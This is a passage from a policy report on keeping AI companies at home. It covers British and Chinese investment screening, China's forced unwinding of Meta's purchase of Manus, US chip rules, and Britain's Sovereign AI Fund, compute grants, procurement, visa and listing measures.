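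Foreign venture capital can also go unnoticed because it comes in small stakes. Five American funds with 15 per cent each would own three quarters of a company, and none of them would have to notify the British government. Ministers could call in an investment for review if it brought real influence, but only if they heard about it. American law is stricter here, and CFIUS can review a small stake in a sensitive company if it comes with a board seat or access to technical secrets.

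Founders can avoid the question altogether by registering their company in Delaware before it has any value. If they start in Britain and later add an American parent company, the parent acquires the British company and may have to notify the government. The government plans to exempt some internal reorganisations but has not said which, Baker McKenzie notes. An exemption that covered such a move would give Britain even less warning. China's order on Manus applied even though the company had already moved to Singapore, which is further than British law could reach in a similar case.

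### Does screening frighten investors away?

The British figures don't show an obvious effect. Notifications rose by 46 per cent in two years, but 72 per cent of those the government accepted last year involved a British buyer, and many came from routine defence suppliers. Britain also collects almost four times as many notifications as Germany, according to *It’s that time of the year again* (Mitchell, Daniel and colleagues, 2026). This suggests that the British total reflects broad notification rules more than a surge in foreign investment.

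Chinese investors have the most reason to stay away. They were linked to 2 per cent of accepted notifications in 2025–26 but 30 per cent of in-depth reviews. Baker McKenzie suggests that their interest in British companies may be shrinking, because their share of in-depth reviews was 41 per cent two years earlier. But the number of reviews linked to Chinese investors was about the same in 2024–25 (32 per cent of 56) and 2025–26 (30 per cent of 60), at about 18 each year. In the United States, Chinese investors filed 33 notices in 2025, more than investors from any other country.

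These counts leave out buyers who were deterred from making an offer. *U.S. National Security and De-Globalization* (Godsell, Lel and Miller, 2023) used share deals over a longer period to compare American companies before and after Congress tightened screening in 2007. It found that foreign takeovers became less common among the companies most exposed to the new rules. This is better evidence of deterrence than an annual count, though some of the deterred buyers may have been ones Congress wanted to keep out.

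Delay and uncertainty are bigger risks than a ban for American buyers of British companies. They were linked to 28 per cent of accepted notifications and only two final orders. But five months is a long wait for an AI start-up that is running out of money, and RUSI expects decisions to remain hard to predict under Andy Burnham's government, which cares more about sovereignty. In the government's consultation, 78 per cent of respondents said they understood what makes an intervention more likely, up from 63 per cent in 2023. However, only 36 people or organisations answered online, and 39 per cent of them were law firms, whose work requires them to understand this. A founder choosing where to register a company probably knows much less, and may pick the country whose government seems least likely to block a sale.

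## How does China keep its AI founders and companies at home?

The founders of Manus moved their company from Beijing to Singapore and sold it to Meta, and the Chinese government made them undo the sale. This is the best-documented case of a state recovering an AI company that had already left. China has since published general rules that make it riskier to leave this way. The United States has also given Chinese founders good reasons to leave.

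### From Beijing to Singapore

Xiao Hong founded Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. Its first product was a browser extension that let people use several AI models through one interface, according to *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). In March 2025 the company released Manus, an AI agent that can open web pages, write code and deliver finished files. The company doesn't train foundation models, and Manus runs on outside ones, such as Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Manus的生存悖论* (Huxiu, 2026). It is therefore not a frontier AI company, but China treated it as a strategic firm.

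Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in Manus in April 2025, and one of its partners joined the Manus board. American rules in force since January 2025 forbid some investments in Chinese AI companies and require investors to report others. Senator John Cornyn accused Benchmark of subsidising America's biggest adversary in AI, according to Fortune (2025). Semafor, a news site, reported in May that the US Treasury had sent Benchmark questions about the deal. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that the rules did not apply, partly because Manus built on other companies' models.

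In July the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and cut its staff in China. By December its annualised revenue had passed $100 million, and it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. The companies never disclosed the price, but press reports put it at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Meta promised that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China. These promises were meant to reassure Washington, but Beijing could also see from them what China would lose.

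### How the sale came undone

On 8 January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with rules including those on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment. In March officials summoned Xiao and the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing and then stopped them from leaving the country, according to RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA* (2026), citing a Financial Times report.

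On 27 April, an office inside the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, prohibited foreign investment in the "Manus acquisition project" and ordered the parties to revoke the deal. Xinhua announced the decision in one sentence, and the office gave no reasons.

Meta had owned Manus for four months by then. At the start of June it barred Manus's staff from its internal data and stopped its own employees from using Manus's tools for internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026). The founders were trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back, but in the end some of its former investors paid Meta $2 billion for it (Caixin, *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer*, 2026). Manus announced on 11 August that it would become independent again and delete data that certain users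 had created since the sale. It was running independently under its original founders by early September, according to *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (TechNode, 2026).

Chinese law required the parties to restore the situation that existed before the investment. They could return the shares, but Meta's engineers could study Manus from the inside for about five months, and the parties could not undo anything they had learned. Meta has since released its own agent, Muse, but there is no public evidence that it copied Manus.

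### Who owns Manus, and can its founders travel?

Benchmark, Manus's largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not join the buyback. A person close to Manus told Caixin that Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had taken over Benchmark's former stake and become the largest shareholder. The Next Web's *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder* had reported that Tencent would still hold a minority stake.

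On 8 October Manus announced it had raised more than $500 million. The investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG led the round, and Tencent and other existing investors added money, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The Singaporean newspaper values Manus at $4 billion including the new money, so investors in the round bought about an eighth of the company. Tencent is probably still the largest shareholder, though Manus has not published individual stakes. A person close to the deal told the paper that Chinese capital now predominates.

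The investors who bought Manus back paid $2 billion, and two months later the company was valued at about $3.5 billion before new investment. Benchmark had invested at a reported valuation of $500 million, and Meta paid about four times that. The same person said that the original investors had already received their returns from the sale, and that Tencent and others then raised new money to repay Meta. If this is right, Benchmark, the American firm that Cornyn attacked, kept its profit.

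Another unnamed source quoted by Lianhe Zaobao said both founders are allowed to travel again. Xiao was in Singapore on 28 September for the launch of a new version of Manus, which is good evidence that he can travel. The claim about Ji relies on the source alone.

The company is now less Singaporean. It still has its overseas headquarters, but all 17 jobs it advertised on the day of the funding announcement were in Beijing, and it is reportedly preparing a product for the Chinese market. Chinese ownership may also cause trouble with suppliers. Since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies majority-owned by companies based in China. Huxiu still listed Anthropic's Claude among Manus's models in October 2026. Whether the ban covers Manus depends on ownership stakes that are not public.

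### How Chinese law reached a company in Singapore

China's current security review of foreign investment took effect in January 2021 and resembles the American and British screening systems. A foreign buyer must file before taking control of a business in certain sensitive fields, including important information technology. *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) explains that a buyer can have "control" with much less than half the shares if it can materially influence the company's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Officials have 15 working days for a preliminary look, 30 for a general review and 60 for a special review, which they can extend. They can also undo a sale that has already closed. The losing side can't appeal, because the Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final.

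When Meta bought Manus, it was on paper an American company buying a Singaporean one. A Chinese disputes lawyer writing for Chambers, a legal directory, gives the most careful account of how the deal could count as foreign investment in China. The law covers people who invest in China "directly or indirectly", and the NDRC wrote about a "project" where one would expect a company's name. Engineers in Beijing had built the early version of Manus, and Xiao still held 28 per cent of the Beijing company in early 2025. Officials could therefore treat the work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous matter.

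The lawyer presents this as a reconstruction, and it has a gap. The review rules cover purchases of a domestic enterprise's shares or assets, but according to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), the founders had dissolved the original Chinese company before the sale. If so, it is hard to say which domestic enterprise Meta bought, even indirectly. Officials might answer that the technology was a Chinese asset that should never have left, but they have not published this or any other argument. Morgan Lewis and Zhou both write as if China had adopted a principle that a technology's origin counts for more than a company's address. They may well be right about how officials think, but a decision without reasons can't establish a principle, and no court will be able to clarify it.

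The technology export rules were a weaker tool. A Chinese company needs a licence to export technology that the government lists as restricted, and it may not export technology listed as prohibited. Zhou thinks these rules mattered because the Manus team developed its algorithms and its methods for coordinating several models largely in China. Morgan Lewis points out that the official catalogue has no entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI, and suggests that this is why officials used the security review. The entry that lawyers cite most often dates from 2020 and was aimed at recommendation algorithms. The Chambers article adds that the catalogue restricts speech technology and AI interfaces only if they are designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages.

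Other Chinese lawyers read the catalogue more broadly. Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm argued that Manus's way of learning users' preferences was restricted technology, according to the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). That is possible, since recommendation algorithms also learn preferences. The agent's main abilities, planning a task and using software to carry it out, are harder to fit into the same entry. The commerce ministry said in January that it would look into export controls, but it has never announced that anyone broke them.

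The order worked because Meta and the founders had reasons to obey it, even though neither set of rules allowed Chinese police to act in Singapore. Morgan Lewis argues that China's power over a company that has left depends on who and what it can still reach, such as the founders' relatives, some of the staff or the buyer's Chinese business. Meta stood to lose more by defying Beijing than by giving up Manus. Its social networks are blocked in China, but it earned about $18 billion in 2024 from advertisers based there, roughly nine times what it paid for Manus.

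The founders were easier to reach because they went to Beijing when officials summoned them. It is uncertain whether officials ever formally banned them from leaving the country. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised them not to leave rather than formally banned them, and on 2 April the commerce ministry said it was unaware of the matter. Somebody under investigation in Beijing would probably stay either way, but the difference matters legally because people can ask for the legal basis of an order and contest it more easily than advice. No public evidence shows that officials threatened either man's family.

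### Security or industrial policy?

Manus was a weak case for a ban under Moran's test, which is whether a buyer would gain something it can't easily get elsewhere. Several companies sold similar agents. Huxiu notes that a rival, Writer, had overtaken Manus on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, and Meta soon had an agent of its own. Zhou also mentions user data connected to China as a likely concern. That is a better security argument, but nobody outside the review knows how much of this data Manus held.

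The Chambers article gives another motive, calling the decision a form of protection for China's AI industry and a warning to others. It argues that Chinese teams use the country's engineers, infrastructure and cheap electricity to build a product, then move abroad to sell it to an American giant. Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore also saw the decision as a signal that Beijing would act to prevent "talent, tech data and capital leakage", according to NTU's *China blocks Meta's acquisition of AI firm Manus* (2026). British ministers would struggle to block a sale on such grounds, but Chinese officials did not have to state their grounds.

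The United States has also acted against a foreign company despite its offshore registration. The Chinese company ByteDance, whose parent is registered in the Cayman Islands, bought Musical.ly, a video app founded in Shanghai and popular in the United States, and merged it into TikTok. The US government reviewed the purchase and later forced a restructuring. But TikTok had about 170 million American users, which gave the government a much more obvious connection to the company, and ByteDance was able to take its case to the Supreme Court.

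### Washington's part in the departures

American investment rules help explain why companies like Manus leave China. According to Morgan Lewis, pension funds and other large investors worry about their money ending up in Chinese AI, so they question the venture capital firms they invest in. Those firms then ask start-ups to cut their Chinese ties as a condition of funding. A contract may require key staff to leave China or the company to stop serving Chinese customers. It may also require the company to buy back the investor's shares if a regulator intervenes.

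Each step that makes a company look less Chinese to Washington can look to Beijing like an attempt to move technology out of China. After the NDRC's decision, American officials could also argue that a company China can still give orders to has not really left. The law firm Morgan Lewis concludes that no restructuring fully satisfies both governments. That is a fair reading of the Manus case, but one case is weak evidence for such a general claim, and law firms earn money from clients who worry about these risks.

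The American investment rules explain only part of Manus's move abroad. Manus had set up a Singaporean company around 2023, before those rules took effect. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their models in China, so a company that wanted to build its product on Claude had a practical reason to leave. Most of its paying customers were also likely to be abroad.

In November 2026 the United States made it harder for AI companies that stay in China to get computing power. Chinese laboratories had been using advanced Nvidia chips without importing them by renting computing power from data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, a leading Chinese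 model maker, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). It may keep some access, because some suppliers may get licences.

American security officials want the rule to slow Chinese models, but it also makes leaving China more attractive to founders who need a lot of computing power. Earlier American chip rules counted a company as Chinese if its ultimate parent had its headquarters in China. If officials apply the same test here, opening a branch office in Singapore would not help, and a founder would have to move the whole company.

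### What has changed for other companies

Two sets of published rules now cover much of what Manus did. One set, on overseas investment, took effect on 1 July 2026. It forbids investors to transfer prohibited technology by sending technical staff abroad, organising work there or giving guidance across borders, according to The Jerusalem Post. It also lets the State Council, China's cabinet, review overseas investments and asset transfers that may affect national security and order investors to sell their shares. The rule on sending staff abroad may not apply to a company whose technology isn't in China's catalogue of prohibited exports. The review power isn't limited to technology in the catalogue, and officials could use it before a company has finished moving.

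The other set of rules, on leaving and entering the country, took effect on 15 September. Government departments can stop a Chinese citizen from leaving if they breach export control, technology trade or similar rules and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security. DLA Piper's *China's new exit and entry regulation* notes that a technology-related ban has no fixed time limit. People who commit crimes overseas that endanger national security face an exit ban of six months to three years after they return. Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which saw the rules as another sign of how serious China is about stopping transfers of key technology.

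This power has limits on paper. Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, stress that it applies only to people who have broken a rule, so officials can't hold an engineer in the country merely because of the engineer's job or employer. The wording probably wouldn't have covered Xiao and Ji, since nobody has shown that they broke the export rules. But a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times pointed out that the phrase "may endanger" lets officials act before any harm occurs. As of 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company that studied the text, had found no reported use of the power.

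The evidence for limits on funding is weaker. In April Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese regulators had told several technology companies to refuse American money unless the government approved it. Reuters relayed the report and named Moonshot and StepFun, another model maker, among those companies. It first wrote that regulators had also told ByteDance of similar restrictions, then corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" them. The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms* noted that no Chinese official had confirmed any of this. If the report is accurate, Moonshot needs Chinese approval to take American money, in addition to the US approval its suppliers need to rent it American chips.

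Reports of travel limits on AI staff predate the Manus case and also rest on anonymous sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The Information, a technology news site, reported that some employees of DeepSeek, the Hangzhou model maker, had handed in their passports. DeepSeek could have asked for the passports on its own, so this report doesn't prove that the government ordered it.

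Manus is the clearest example of a company that reversed a move abroad, and even it has only partly returned. In June it was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). Founders who quietly drop a plan to leave have no reason to announce it, so the public can't tell how many have.

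### Does coercion work?

The Manus case went well for the Chinese government. Meta, an American company, lost a product it had already paid for, and the replacement owners are mostly Chinese. Manus is hiring in Beijing again and is worth about twice what Meta paid. Any founder who planned to build a product in China and then sell it to an American buyer has seen that such a sale can be undone.

China kept the company partly by force and partly because investors put up more than $2.5 billion between August and October, first to repay Meta and then to fund the business. Without those investors, the NDRC could still have blocked the sale, but the company would have had no money to continue while Meta was shutting it out of its systems. A country with less private capital could copy China's law and get a much worse result.

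The decision also changes when it is safest for founders to leave. If China's power depends on where a team first developed its technology and on what remains in the country, a founder can reduce the risk by leaving before the company has built much there. HeyGen, which makes AI-generated videos, began in Shenzhen and had moved to Los Angeles before Benchmark led its funding round in 2024. A Chinese graduate of an American university could go further and develop the technology in California from the start. China would then not get years of work from the company, as it did from Manus before July 2025, and it would have no sale to block.

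But founders who leave early must give up Chinese engineers and customers before they know whether their product will succeed, and most start-ups fail. They may also meet suspicion in the United States, where Manus had trouble even though an American investor sat on its board. Many founders will probably stay and accept that their eventual buyer must be Chinese. Those who already have foreign degrees, visas and job offers are the most likely to leave early, and they include many of the researchers China would most like to keep.

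It is too soon to tell whether these measures do China more good than harm, because the order is seven months old and the exit rules are less than three months old. A count of blocked sales would be little help in measuring the harm, because it leaves out companies that founders start abroad. Data on where Chinese AI researchers register their companies over the next few years would be better evidence.

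## Can money, computing power and listing rules keep a company at home?

China could summon the founders of Manus to Beijing. Most democracies have no such power over a founder who wants to leave, so they try to make staying more attractive. They offer investment, computing power, contracts, visas and tax relief, and they change the rules for companies and stock markets. Researchers have followed thousands of start-ups across borders and know fairly well who leaves and where they go, but much less about which of these offers would have changed a founder's mind.

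### Why start-ups move

Money is probably the main reason companies leave. A start-up can raise its first few million pounds in London or Paris, but for several hundred million it has to approach a few large funds, most of them American. These investors know American company law and like the people they back to be nearby. The European Investment Bank interviewed founders for a study of why companies leave the EU. Demands from investors, especially American ones, sometimes triggered the move, according to Portugal Global's *Why innovative startups and scaleups relocate from the EU*.

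Some founders move to be near customers. An American software company can sell to a huge market in one language, while a French one soon has to deal with foreign buyers and foreign employment law. According to INSME's *Relocation trends of EU Startups and Scaleups*, the bank's study covers companies that leave for larger, more unified markets and friendlier regulation as well as for capital. Experienced sales staff are also easier to hire abroad.

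Computing power and energy prices affect where data centres are built more than where companies are based. In April 2026 OpenAI withdrew from Stargate, a large data centre project in north-east England, because of high energy costs and concerns over copyright law, as Shehadi reported in *Anthropic expands in London as it looks beyond Pentagon dispute*. Days later it signalled that it would more than double its British workforce. Engineers in London can use machines in Texas or Norway, so cheaper electricity might bring Britain more data centres but no more head offices.

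Tax on share options can make it harder for start-ups to hire. They can't match the salaries at large companies, so they pay partly in options, which let an employee buy shares later at today's price. If a country taxes the gain as soon as the employee buys the shares, the employee may owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. This is a weak reason to move the head office, though, because an engineer living in London generally pays British tax wherever the employer is registered.

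Founders and investors eventually think about selling shares to the public. New York has more investors who specialise in technology, and many founders expect them to pay more for the same company. A company that lists there need not move. Arm listed in New York and kept its headquarters in Cambridge.

### What the studies found

Stefan Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun of the Technical University of Munich tracked the headquarters of 11,000 venture-backed start-ups from 17 European countries for *Venture Capital and the International Relocation of Startups*, published in *Research Policy*. About 6 per cent of the companies moved abroad, and 85 per cent of those moves were to the United States. Most of a relocated company's staff ended up in the new country. The movers accounted for 17 per cent of the value created by all the start-ups, so the average mover was worth about three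 times as much as the average company that stayed.

Other researchers found lower rates of relocation. *New evidence on startup relocation*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), estimates that 3.3 to 4.3 per cent of European start-ups with venture capital relocated, against only 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of similar companies without it. Many moved in their first years, and manufacturers moved less often than companies with few physical assets. Science|Business reported that almost three quarters of the movers went to the United States and 7 per cent to Britain. Michiel Scheffer, who heads the EU's main fund for innovative start-ups, welcomed the figures because he hears "a lot of urban legends" about departures.

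*The new argonauts*, by Shi, Sorenson and Waguespack, used a larger database collected over 20 years and found 1,078 companies that moved, or 1.4 per cent of the sample. The rate may be lower partly because the database includes many American companies, which have less reason to leave. The best predictor of where a company went was the location of its existing investors and their contacts. Start-ups did not appear to move mainly to find staff or customers.

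All three studies link foreign investors to companies moving abroad, but none of them proves that the investors cause the move. An American fund may ask a company to relocate. But a founder who already plans to live in California may look for an American fund first, and the most promising companies may attract both American money and American customers. The JRC compared similar companies with and without venture capital, but that doesn't remove this problem, because company accounts don't show a founder's ambition. *Follow the Money*, by Braun, Weik and Achleitner, tried to correct for American investors choosing better companies. It still found that foreign investors made it more likely that a company would be sold or listed abroad and that its founders would emigrate. That is better evidence of cause, though any such correction rests on assumptions about how investors choose.

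The 17 per cent figure also overstates what Europe lost, since some of that value may exist only because the companies moved. Annamaria Conti and Jorge Guzman compared Israeli start-ups that went to the United States with ones that stayed, and tried to allow for the fact that better companies are more likely to go. The movers raised more money, registered more American trademarks (a sign that they were selling there), and were more likely to find a buyer, usually at a higher price. They did not produce more patents, so moving seems to have made the companies more valuable without making them more inventive.

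Conti and Guzman count a sale at a good price as a success. It is one for the founders, but a government that wants to keep companies independent would not count it that way. Britain's complaint about DeepMind is that its founders sold it to a rich American company.

Startups that moved raised $60 million on average, while those that stayed raised $20 million, according to *Startups Suffer From A Lack Of International Strategy*, a summary of research at Cornell University. That gap is a poor guide to the benefit of moving, because much of it could come from which companies chose to move. In *Essays on Finance and Entrepreneurship in a Global Venture Capital Landscape*, Weik (2023) examined how European companies' performance changed after they moved and concluded that the main American advantages were more venture capital and more willingness to take risks.

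These samples include very few companies that train frontier models. Such companies need far more capital than an ordinary software start-up. If companies move abroad for money, frontier companies probably have a stronger reason to go.

### Britain's £500 million fund

The British government opened its Sovereign AI Fund in April 2026 with £500 million. The fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a start-up, on the same terms as private investors. Its paper *From investment to sovereignty* (2026) argues that early money and practical help from the state will give companies roots in Britain and attract the private capital they need to stay. Investing early makes sense because many start-ups leave in their first years.

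The fund first invested in Callosum, whose software lets different kinds of chips and models work together, according to Computer Weekly. It has since backed David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, and Sovereign AI (2026) announced a stake in CuspAI, a Cambridge company that uses AI to design materials. In October it invested in the security start-up Augur and gave the company time on Britain's most powerful supercomputer, according to Tech.eu's *The UK government's £500M VC fund invests in UK security startup Augur* (2026). Its November investments included Fractile, a chip designer, and Agon, a defence company described in the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund* (2026).

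The government treats the size of each investment as commercially sensitive, according to DSIT's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*. But most of these companies raised far more than the fund could have supplied. The table compares the fund's usual maximum of £10 million with several recent sums, using Tech.eu's figures for Callosum and Isomorphic Labs. It includes Mistral and Anthropic, which are not in the fund's portfolio, for scale.

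| Company | Money raised | £10 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Callosum | €86 million | 14 per cent |
| CuspAI | $450 million | 3 per cent |
| Fractile | Over £500 million | Under 2 per cent |
| Isomorphic Labs | €1.8 billion | 0.6 per cent |
| Mistral, September 2026 | €3 billion | 0.4 per cent |
| Anthropic, stock market listing | $81 billion | 0.02 per cent |

An investment of £10 million could matter a good deal to Callosum, but it would have made little difference to Fractile. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) reports that Fractile was worth over £5 billion after its funding round, so £10 million would buy less than 0.2 per cent of it and give the government almost no say over where the company moves. The three private investors named in the announcement, CapitalG, Lightspeed and Redpoint, are all American. The fund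 may have helped to attract them, but the research suggests that companies with such investors are the most likely to leave.

Isomorphic Labs is an even odder choice for a sovereign fund, because it belongs to Alphabet. The UK government's announcement, *Government's Sovereign AI invests in British founded AI company*, stresses that Demis Hassabis founded the company in London and that it has its headquarters there. Reich's standard was where the work happens, and by that standard the investment is a reasonable use of public money. But it does little to increase British control of the company, and Alphabet hardly needed the money.

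Darling's *Who owns the future?* reported that more than a third of the companies backed through the fund were American-owned, based on freedom of information requests by his organisation, The New Contract. The fund had announced only about ten companies by then, so a third would be three or four. He also found that the government had attached no conditions to its investments, and argued that this leaves it helpless if a company moves or sells itself to a technology giant. That overstates the problem a little, because ministers can still review a sale on security grounds, but they have no comparable power over a founder who moves.

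Conditions would also make the fund's money less attractive. A promising start-up can usually choose between investors, and its founders would hesitate to take £5 million from one that could forbid them to move or sell. Later investors might offer less for a company bound by such conditions, so the fund could end up with companies that nobody else wanted to back.

In June Peter Kyle, then business secretary, promised that the state would take bigger stakes and more risks. City AM's *Peter Kyle vows state will take bigger stakes* gives two examples, £25 million each for Kraken, an energy software company, and Wayve, which makes self-driving technology. Much of the money was to come from billions of pounds in aid that the government had already announced, according to AJ Bell's *State to take 'aggressive' stakes in UK firms; offer AI bootcamps*. Kyle also wanted officials to help companies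 past regulatory obstacles, as they reportedly had for Wayve. Such help costs the government little, and it may be worth more than the £25 million to a company waiting for permission to test its cars.

### Computing time

A start-up backed by the fund can get up to one million free GPU hours on public supercomputers (a GPU is the kind of chip that trains most AI models, and a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). That is enough to run about 114 chips for a year, which could support serious research or a small specialised model. A frontier company with 100,000 chips uses the same amount in ten hours.

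Start-ups want the offer. In three months the fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million GPU hours, and it then doubled the supply, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Meeting those requests would take all 5,448 GPUs of Isambard-AI, the large public machine in Bristol, about 17 months. The shortage is real, but the total exaggerates what applicants would have bought, because people tend to ask for more when something is free.

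The UK government's £1.1 billion AI sovereignty plan sets aside £750 million for a national supercomputer and British chip capabilities, according to SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*. In the same article, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting warned that a country whose best models belong to foreign companies may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

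Free computing time gives a company a reason to stay while the grant lasts. Afterwards, the company can take the trained model anywhere unless the grant's terms forbid it.

### The state as first customer

A contract can be a stronger tie than a grant, because a company has to keep staff near a customer who expects ongoing help. A contract also lets a young company show other buyers that its product works. When Tract's founders closed their British AI company, they blamed the lack of such customers.

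In June the British government offered to buy AI chips from local companies to keep those companies in the country, according to Bloomberg (2026). The offer lets a chip designer show investors a likely buyer before it has a finished chip. Bloomberg also noted that American companies had so far gained the most from British AI contracts. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* also aims to connect public purchasing with investment. At the end of August the Treasury announced a £100 million competition for British AI companies to improve public services (HM Treasury, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, 2026).

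It is too early to know whether any of this keeps companies in Britain. Darling cites a Harvard Business School study that linked France's preference for open-source software in public purchasing to a 9 to 18 per cent annual rise in technology start-ups. That is encouraging for the number of companies that start in a country, but it does not show whether they stay. Trade agreements also limit how far ministers can favour British bidders, except where national security is involved.

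Britain ran a stronger version of this policy for its computer industry. In 1968 the government helped merge the main British computer makers into ICL, took about a tenth of the shares, paid for research and gave ICL preference when departments bought large machines. ICL had a guaranteed customer but sold too little abroad to keep up with IBM. It needed a £200 million loan guarantee in 1981 and came to depend on Fujitsu's chips. Another British company bought ICL in 1984, and Fujitsu bought 80 per cent of it in 1990.

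In 1978 the National Enterprise Board, a state holding company, promised the chip maker Inmos £50 million, very roughly £300 million in today's money and far more than the Sovereign AI Fund normally offers. The government sold its 76 per cent stake to the British company Thorn EMI in 1984 for £95 million, before Inmos had become a lasting success, and the Franco-Italian chip maker SGS-Thomson bought Inmos five years later. Britain still kept some of the skills it had paid for, because many of the engineers stayed around Bristol and worked for later chip companies. Fractile now plans to expand there.

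### Share options, visas and company forms

Britain already treats share options generously in small companies. Under its Enterprise Management Incentives scheme, employees normally pay no income tax when they buy their shares, only capital gains tax when they sell at a profit. In April 2026 the government raised the scheme's limits from 250 employees and £30 million of gross assets to 500 employees and £120 million. This should help growing start-ups hire, but a company that raises £500 million in cash, as Fractile just did, immediately exceeds the asset limit and can't grant new options under the scheme. A successful AI company therefore outgrows the scheme at about the stage when it starts to compete with American companies for senior researchers.

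Visa support addresses a narrower problem, hiring researchers from abroad. The Sovereign AI Fund pays for each company's first ten fast-track visas for research staff and promises a decision within one working day. This could determine whether a foreign researcher joins a company of 20 people, but it would make little difference to a large laboratory. The fund has not published how many researchers have come on these visas.

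The European Commission has proposed EU Inc., an optional company form meant to make it easier for start-ups to operate across the EU. Founders could register online within 48 hours and use the form in all 27 member states. An American investor would then need to understand one set of company rules instead of 27, and founders would have less reason to set up a Delaware parent company. Tax law and most employment law would still differ between countries. The Israeli evidence suggests a further limit, because the start-ups that moved in Conti and Guzman's study gained from American investors, customers and buyers, which a new legal form would not provide.

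### Burnham's change of course

Jonathan Reynolds had replaced Kyle as business secretary by late July, when Andy Burnham became prime minister. Darling cites a Financial Times report that Burnham's team planned a "reset" of AI strategy that would put less effort into courting the big American cloud companies and more into building British alternatives.

Burnham began by abolishing the science and technology department and dividing its work among several departments (Ball, 2026, *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*). The AI Security Institute went to a new department serving the prime minister, frontier technology to the business department, and the government's AI incubator to the culture department. Ministers wanted technology policy to be part of every department's work, but Ball worries that they have spread it too thinly for anyone to manage. A start-up that wants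 investment, a contract and visas may now have to deal with several departments, whereas Kyle had been planning to give fast-growing companies a single contact.

The October budget seems to add to the old strategy more than replace it. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports that the chancellor, John Healey, announced over £700 million for AI safety and British technology companies. Most of the larger items concern security, and the Sovereign AI Fund gets £60 million. The new biosecurity laboratory will rely on up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). *Resilience or reliance* (Koopman, 2026) reports that British technology executives had asked a month earlier for more than £20 billion for AI infrastructure. The executives would benefit from such spending, but a government that wanted to replace American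 suppliers would need to spend an amount closer to £20 billion than to £700 million.

Britain received 48 per cent of Europe's venture capital in the first part of 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* (2026), so it does not obviously lack early investment by European standards. Finding British investors for later rounds is harder.

### What Britain offered Anthropic

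Britain has also tried to attract Anthropic, an American company. After the company fell out with the Pentagon, officials in Britain's technology department worked on proposals for a larger London office and a dual listing, in which a company's shares trade on two exchanges, according to Engadget's *The UK government reportedly wants Anthropic to expand its presence in London*, which cites the Financial Times. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, reportedly also wrote to Dario Amodei.

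Anthropic announced the office in mid-April 2026, when it had a little over 200 people in London. The office has room for 800, but that figure is not a commitment to hire. Rowan Wilkinson of the think tank Chatham House told Shehadi that the quarrel with the Pentagon might have hastened the expansion, but that Britain's economy and talent could well have brought it within a few years anyway. OpenAI's growth in London at the same time supports her view, because OpenAI had no such quarrel.

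Anthropic listed in New York, where its shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November at an issue price of $83. It was the biggest initial public offering ever, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. The company raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (The Irish Times, 2026).

Britain has done a lot to make London a more attractive place to list. In 2024 the financial regulator made it easier for founders to keep shares with extra votes and dropped compulsory shareholder votes on many large deals. Since November 2025, buyers of shares in newly listed companies have had a three-year exemption from the 0.5 per cent tax on share purchases. These changes remove some reasons to avoid London, but a company's advisers will still ask where investors will pay most for its shares.

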